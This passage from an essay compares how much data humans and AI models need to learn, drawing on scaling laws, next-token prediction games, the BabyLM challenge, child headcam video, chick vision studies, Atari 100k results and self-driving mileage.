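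A program that produces such grids is tiny compared with a genome, so a very short prior can help a network learn language. But a 1.6-fold saving makes B only about 12% smaller. Closing the 120,000-fold gap between an adult and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 25 separate savings of this size, multiplied together. Evolution, however, had far longer to search than these researchers did. The saving on web text also rose from 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold as the models grew from 1.6 billion to 3 billion parameters, though two sizes are too few to predict the saving at a hundred times that scale.

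### Skills too recent for evolution

The strongest argument against an evolutionary explanation is that people also quickly learn things their ancestors never did. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument to Patel in November 2025. He accepted that evolution might explain why people see and move so well, but said that mathematics and programming are too recent for selection to have prepared anyone for them. He argued that people's ability to learn them suggests that humans have a better way of learning in general.

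Patel adds that models still need enormous amounts of data for each new skill after pretraining, though they should learn as quickly as an educated adult if pretraining stands in for evolution. His Dwarkesh Podcast essay describes an industry with billions of dollars in annual revenue that pays hundreds of experts per skill to write examples, grading criteria and explanations. An educated person, he writes, doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. A common training method also has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might attempt a textbook problem once or twice.

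This argument is persuasive against the idea that evolution gave people specific knowledge, but less persuasive against the idea that it gave them general priors, which can help with recent skills too. Video games are more recent than mathematics, yet the players Dubey and colleagues studied learned a game quickly, largely because they expected it to contain objects that behave in familiar ways. A programmer may also rely on older abilities, such as language, planning and keeping track of where things are. And people don't learn mathematics especially quickly, since most of them need a decade of schooling.

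We also can't infer the minimum data a model needs from what companies spend on expert data. Customers want reliable results, and buying more examples may be cheaper than finding a method that needs fewer. Amodei gave Patel a different explanation, which is that all this practice is meant to make models generalise, not to teach them every skill separately. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly to other text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and generalised much better. Amodei expects the same to happen as practice tasks become more varied. If he is right, each additional skill should require less expert data.

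In-context learning is the best evidence that pretrained models can learn quickly. A model can read a few examples of an unfamiliar notation and then use it correctly, or read the instructions for a new software interface and write code that works with it. Its parameters don't change, so all the adaptation happens as it processes the text. Amodei recalled giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, which amounts to a rough statistical regression. He places in-context learning between people's short-term and long-term learning.

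In these cases, a model needs about as few examples as a person does. This undermines any claim that artificial networks always learn slowly, and supports the idea that much of the human advantage comes from what people bring to a task. Patel responded by asking why, if models can learn so well on the fly, companies still build special environments to teach them to use ordinary office software.

Part of the answer may be that in-context learning doesn't last. A model loses what it learned from a text once the text leaves its context, unless somebody saves notes or trains the model again. The amount of text is also limited. Amodei mentions contexts of a million tokens, about as much language as a person encounters in 25 days. An apprentice who spends three years learning a trade takes in over 40 times as much and remembers a good deal of it.

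In-context learning also doesn't explain where the ability to learn quickly comes from. Models acquire it through pretraining on trillions of tokens and store it in up to terabytes of parameters, while a child becomes a quick learner with a genome of 750 megabytes and a few years of experience. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a short program could supply part of this ability. After training only on grids generated by such a program, their models had 22 times as many attention units that look back for an earlier copy of the current pattern as untrained models did. Researchers think these units are important for in-context learning. But nobody has yet used a short program to produce a network that learns a whole language from as little text as a child hears.

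## Humans, animals and models given similar experience

An adult human and a frontier model differ greatly in how much text they have been exposed to and in their initial state before learning, and they are usually tested differently. Any of these differences could make people look more data-efficient than they are. Several research groups have reduced these differences by giving two learners similar experience or scoring them on the same task. The gap between the learners then shrinks or disappears for some abilities and stays large for others.

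### Guessing the next word

The Chinchilla formula is about predicting tokens, so the most direct comparison is to have people do the same task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) paid 60 people to guess how passages of web text continued, one token at a time. A website showed the right answer after each guess. Participants averaged 29% correct over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, scored higher than every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven participants who made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

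Some of the deficit comes from the format, since people don't normally think in tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because whole words are easier for people to guess or because the filter removed rare names, which models know well. Goldstein and colleagues had found a smaller gap in 2022 using a podcast transcript, with 50 people together scoring 28% and GPT-2 scoring 36%.

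Accuracy isn't the same as loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated people's loss with a second game, played by 54 people. Each round showed two possible next tokens, one from the original text and one generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The players said how likely they thought each was. These comparisons are enough to calculate a probability. If a person thinks "coffee" is half as likely as "tea" and "water" a quarter as likely, and nothing else is possible, the probability of "tea" is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. The researchers used about ten alternatives per passage and corrected for how often GPT-2 small would propose each one.

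By this measure too, people did worse than GPT-2 small. The human loss is uncertain because the game covered only 120 passages and some players found the scoring confusing. Players could also choose from only 11 probabilities, between 1% and 99%. Shlegeris and colleagues think the human loss was high partly because people are bad at stating probabilities. They reject an older, much better figure for people, a perplexity of 12 against GPT-3's 20.5. The human figure came from asking people how human various sentences sounded, fitting a curve to the ratings for weak models' sentences, and extending the curve far beyond those models.

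The loss of 3.49 that the 2022 formula predicts for an adult may be roughly how well people predict text, in which case it is less of a problem for the trade-off view than it seemed. GPT-Neo-125M beat every player at guessing, and its perplexity of about 29 on a different collection of text corresponds to a loss of 3.4. Reading times are also consistent with this. People slow down at words they didn't expect, and Oh and Schuler reported in 2023 that language models predict these delays best after about 2 billion training tokens and less well with further training. The compute-optimal network with the brain's predicted loss would have trained on 2.3 billion. The agreement may be a coincidence, since predicting where readers slow down isn't the same as matching their loss.

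Networks can also reach this level with a human amount of text. Kim et al. and Q Labs trained heavily regularised networks on 100 to 200 million tokens and got losses between about 3.05 and 3.5. They used different text from the Redwood game and divided it into different tokens, so we can't compare the losses exactly. Still, a network that has read no more than an adult may already predict text better than an adult can.

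If so, people have no advantage in data efficiency on the scale the Chinchilla formula uses. This counts against the version of the different-curve view in which an adult's data term for text is as small as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The result fits the trade-off view more easily but gives it little support. Networks with a few billion parameters do as well as people with the same amount of text, so the brain's other 99.99 trillion synapses don't appear to save any data here.

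The human advantage must then lie in other abilities. People write more coherently than GPT-2, although they are worse at predicting the next token. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer has to find only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to estimate the probability of all of them, including names and facts that few people know. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly says that models may have predicted better because they can store more general knowledge, and adds that a system can predict tokens well and still plan badly.

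No formula in N and D describes how both people and networks learn to follow a long argument or pick up a new trade. The two views could be restated for such abilities, but we don't know what the curves would look like, or whether adding parameters would reduce the data needed by more than it does for loss. A person who had trained for years at guessing tokens might also do much better than these players, as chess players do after years of study. This comparison measures how people perform on the models' task, while the remaining ones use tasks closer to what people and animals learn to do.

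### Models trained on as many words as a child hears

Children learn to speak from fewer than 100 million words. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests. Entrants in the BabyLM competition try to find out what a model can learn from about as much language as a child gets. They may use any design but can train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category.

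*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest published results. Longer training had helped in 2024, so the organisers limited entrants to about ten passes over the text. They thought it unrealistic for a child to hear the same sentence dozens or hundreds of times. Winning entries included a diffusion language model and a mixture-of-experts model. The most popular idea was to present the text in order of difficulty, as parents and schools roughly do, but changes to the network or its training objective worked better.

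Feedback from larger models and training on images have helped language models less than one might expect. In one category, a larger language model could correct the student model's writing or give it other feedback, yet scores were generally higher in the text-only category with 100 million words. In another, entrants trained models on captioned images as well as text. None of these models beat the organisers' own in 2024, and image-trained models still had lower scores in 2025. These results are only weak evidence against the idea that sight supplies most of what a child needs to learn language, because a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for watching somebody pour a cup of tea while talking about it. The organisers also suspect that the design of the category may partly explain the low scores.

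The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. In the first round, the best entries outperformed leading large language models on tests of grammar and language understanding. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared models from several studies and found that those trained on realistic amounts and kinds of text generally scored below humans. People can also judge a sentence on its own, which is harder than choosing between two versions as the models do.

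GPT-2 models trained on BabyLM text only partly learn to handle questions in which a word has moved far from its usual place. In "What did she say that he bought?", for example, a listener has to connect "what", the thing bought, to a verb six words later. The models often fail to extend this pattern to related constructions.

The organisers wanted to simplify the competition by testing models only with prompts, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn from their context. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the attention units needed for in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 9 to 19 times as much language as an adult has encountered. A three-year-old, who has heard much less language, can learn a new word after hearing it a few times. So models lag behind children in this ability even when both have encountered about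 the same number of words.

The gap doesn't show which view is right, because BabyLM models are tiny. The organisers' best-known baseline for 100 million words has about 120 million parameters, and a brain has over 800,000 times as many synapses. Such a small network should fall short on the trade-off view, but so should any ordinary network on the different-curve view. The competition also doesn't vary model size while holding the text fixed, since the corresponding baseline for 10 million words has only 31 million parameters.

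Even with the word limit, a model's training also differs from a child's experience. Bazin and colleagues point out that transcribed speech made up only about 19% of the training text for the winning entry in the second round, and speech to or by children about 10%. The entry that won the 10-million-word category in the third round used no such speech. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times also processes a billion words in total, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of the earlier rounds replied that people keep learning from what they remember. Bazin and colleagues think this claim needs evidence, because it assumes a lot about how children learn grammar.

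Training models on more realistic text has had mixed effects on their scores. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that language models and children process language in importantly different ways. That slightly favours the view that the brain needs less data to begin with, but a child also has far more synapses than these models have parameters, and a larger network might make better use of the same speech. BabyLM's fourth round, part of the EMNLP 2026 conference, adds Dutch and Chinese to English.

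### Video from a child's point of view

Researchers can match experience more closely by recording it. In 2024, Vong and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on the head by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The model learned to associate video frames with words that adults said at about the same time. When given the name of an object and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62% of the time for 22 common words. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67%.

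The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours, so a general-purpose network can learn some words from very little experience. The test was made easier by using pictures from the same child's video. On clean photographs of unfamiliar examples, the model scored about 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The result fits both views, because the researchers had no matching score for the child and didn't test whether a much larger network would have learned more from the same 61 hours.

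The BabyView project released a larger collection in 2024, with 493 hours of video from children aged between six months and five years. Models improved as they trained on more of it, but they still did worse than models trained on curated collections, especially at vision. This suggests that a child learns more from ordinary, repetitive scenes than current networks do, although these models have also seen far less than a five-year-old, since 493 hours is only about six weeks of waking life.

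Emin Orhan reached a conclusion more favourable to artificial networks in *Scaling may be all you need* (2023). He argued that earlier work had increased the amount of video but neglected network size and image resolution. He increased all three together, training vision transformers with up to 633 million parameters on up to 5,000 hours of video, much of it filmed from a person's point of view. Extrapolating from these results, he estimated that a network with 2.5 billion parameters could recognise objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, about as accurately as people can. It would need 20,000 hours (2.3 years) of video at twice his highest resolution.

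This is one of the few studies in this area that varied network size, and his recipe includes a larger network, which gives the trade-off view some support. But that network would still be far smaller than a brain, and smaller than many language models that run on a laptop. If he is right, recognising objects as well as people do requires neither 100 trillion synapses nor an unusually good way of learning.

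The estimate extends the measured trend by a factor of four in both parameters and video, which is modest for this subject, but accuracy might level off before it reaches the human level. A score on ImageNet also requires some labelled photographs. Recognising objects is a small part of what a two-year-old learns by looking, so the estimate can't be applied to planning or understanding other people.

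### Chicks that have seen one object

Animal experiments allow much tighter control. Samantha and Justin Wood's group at Indiana University hatches chicks in darkness and raises each one alone in a chamber whose walls are screens. For the first week, the only object a chick sees is a single virtual shape that turns through 60 degrees. In the second week, one wall shows the shape from a new angle and the other shows an unfamiliar shape. Chicks usually stay near the object they were raised with, so the time a chick spends near each wall shows whether it recognises that object. The chicks did well on all 11 new views, even though a change of angle could alter the image more than a change of object.

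Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built the same chambers in a video game engine. They moved a virtual camera around each one and collected up to 80,000 images, a little over two hours at ten images a second. They then trained small vision transformers on these images without labels. Each network learned to give similar descriptions to images taken within 300 milliseconds of each other, because such images usually show the same thing from slightly different positions.

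The transformers recognised the object at least as well as the chicks did. A convolutional network, which has weight sharing built in, scored about 7% higher than the main transformer, as we would expect if a good prior reduces the data needed. But even the transformer, which has no built-in knowledge of space, learned enough from one object to match the chicks.

The networks had help that the chicks didn't. To read out a network's answer, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 11,000 labelled images of both shapes, usually from 11 of the 12 angles. A chick gets no labels and hasn't seen the second shape before. When the classifier learned from only one angle, the networks still did about as well as the chicks. A version that used no labels at any stage did better than chance.

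The amount of data a chick receives is also hard to estimate. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a visual system may learn from a new image every tenth of a second, which would give a chick that sleeps half the time about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in a week. The networks saw 80,000 different images 100 times each, for a total of 8 million. They therefore had a fortieth as much data as the chicks if repeats are not counted, and nearly three times as much if they are. Unlike the networks, the chicks could also choose where to look.

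A study by Pandey and colleagues is unusually relevant because it compared networks of different sizes trained on the same amounts of data. The researchers wanted to know whether larger networks need more data. They trained networks with 1, 3, 6 or 9 layers, and the same number of attention heads per layer as layers, on 1,250, 10,000 or 80,000 images. The smallest network did worse than the others, but the other three improved almost identically as they received more images. Among those three, the larger networks needed neither more data nor less.

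If larger networks needed less data for this task, the nine-layer network should have done as well on 10,000 images as the three-layer network did on some larger number. It didn't, which is weak evidence against the trade-off view. The evidence is weak because the task is to tell two shapes apart, and three layers may already be enough to extract everything useful from the images. All the networks were also very small, so we can't infer much from the experiment about networks with a thousand times as many parameters. The experiment is also a problem for the different-curve view, because an ordinary transformer did as well as an animal without any special learning procedure. A defender of that view can answer that people are exceptional learners and chicks are not.

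### Two hours of Atari

Games let researchers compare how quickly people and programs learn to act. Such comparisons mean little when developers don't try to limit how much a program plays. Knoche estimates that AlphaStar, which reached a high level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, had played for about 13,300 years. The Atari 100k test instead limits a program to 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. The human scores come from a professional games tester who had also practised each game for about two hours.

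*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the strongest programs on this test. The program learns to summarise the screen, predict what each action will lead to, and estimate how many points will follow. Before it acts, it tries out several sequences of moves in its learned model and picks the most promising move. It then trains itself to favour that move from the start next time. It also uses its improved model to find better moves for situations from earlier play, so it keeps learning from the same two hours.

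Scores on this test are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the human gets 1. EfficientZero V2 has a median score of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43, and it beats the human in 15 of the 26 games. About half of its summed score comes from Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix, where fast, accurate reactions keep earning points. The human wins the other 11 games, some by a very large margin.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Program's gain over random play, as a share of the human's |
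|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 1,383% |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 1,244% |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 743% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 118% |
| Ms Pacman | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 29% |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,558 | 19% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 4.5% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

Knoche notes that people beat every program in the comparison at nine games, most of which involve rare rewards or large areas to explore. In Freeway, the player scores only after walking a chicken all the way across a busy road, which EfficientZero V2 never managed. In Private Eye, a detective game, the player has to search a town for clues and return stolen goods. A person can guess this from the pictures, but a program that tries actions until something earns points may never find out. Prior knowledge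 is most useful in games like these, and people play much worse when researchers disguise a game's familiar objects.

The human and the program had the same amount of practice, but the human had also spent a lifetime seeing roads, keys and detectives. That makes the program's 15 wins more impressive. Its 11 losses are harder to interpret, because the human's advantage could have come from a better learning procedure or from experience outside the game.

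The history of the test is more useful for choosing between the views. SimPLe, a 2019 program that also learned a model of each game, had a mean score of 0.44 after the same two hours of play. Five years later, EfficientZero V2 scored more than five times as high. The gain came mainly from better planning and better use of old experience, with a network that fits easily on one computer. Artificial learners can therefore move to a much better curve without anything like 100 trillion parameters, which must be possible if the different-curve view is right.

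A larger network may also make a program more data-efficient. BBF, a rival program, had a mean of 2.25 on this test, nearly matching the data efficiency that the other program got from a cleverer algorithm. BBF used a larger network and repeated old experience more, but had no learned model or planning. The two programs differ in too many ways for us to credit the network's size alone, and Wang and colleagues didn't vary the size of their own network with the amount of play held fixed. Atari games are also much simpler than the world, so both approaches may work less well outside them.

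### Teenagers and self-driving cars

Driving is the least well matched of these comparisons, though people often cite it as the clearest example of human data efficiency. If a teenager learns in 40 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour, she covers 1,200 miles. Waymo's 200 million miles are about 170,000 times that, and Tesla's 10 billion are more than 8 million times that.

Those totals overstate how much driving the cars needed in order to learn. Waymo's cars cover most of their miles carrying passengers, after they have learned to drive, and Tesla's total comes from customers who would have been on the road anyway. The companies also need cars that handle very rare events safely, whereas we let teenagers drive alone while they still crash far more often than experienced adults. However, the totals exclude the billions of further miles Waymo's software trains on in simulation. The teenager's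 1,200 miles also exclude everything she learned before her first lesson.

Knoche thinks the software needs so many miles because the network in the car is small. Both companies already train the software in learned simulators of the road, so Knoche rules out a lack of simulated practice as the reason. The simulators run in data centres and can be as large as the companies like, but the computer in a Tesla has about a seventieth of the memory that a large language model typically runs on. Knoche expects this to limit how reliable the cars can become, however many miles they drive, until the companies install better computers.

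A small network would need more data than a large one, but probably not 170,000 times more. If driving followed the 2022 formula for text, a network with 100 trillion parameters could match one with 32 billion, about the most a Tesla could hold, with about an eighth of the data. This assumes the smaller network trained on the compute-optimal amount. If it trained on 100 trillion tokens instead, the larger one would need about 1/55 as much. Driving may follow a quite different formula, and nobody outside the companies can fit one. But size would have to matter far more for driving than for text to account for most of the difference.

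Nobody has published a comparison of small and large driving networks trained on the same miles, so the argument about memory remains untested. The contrast between the teenager and the car fits the trade-off view, because the car's network is small. It also fits the different-curve view, because the teenager may learn more from each mile. It would also fit a third account, in which a machine that already knew as much about the world as she does would learn to drive at least as efficiently.
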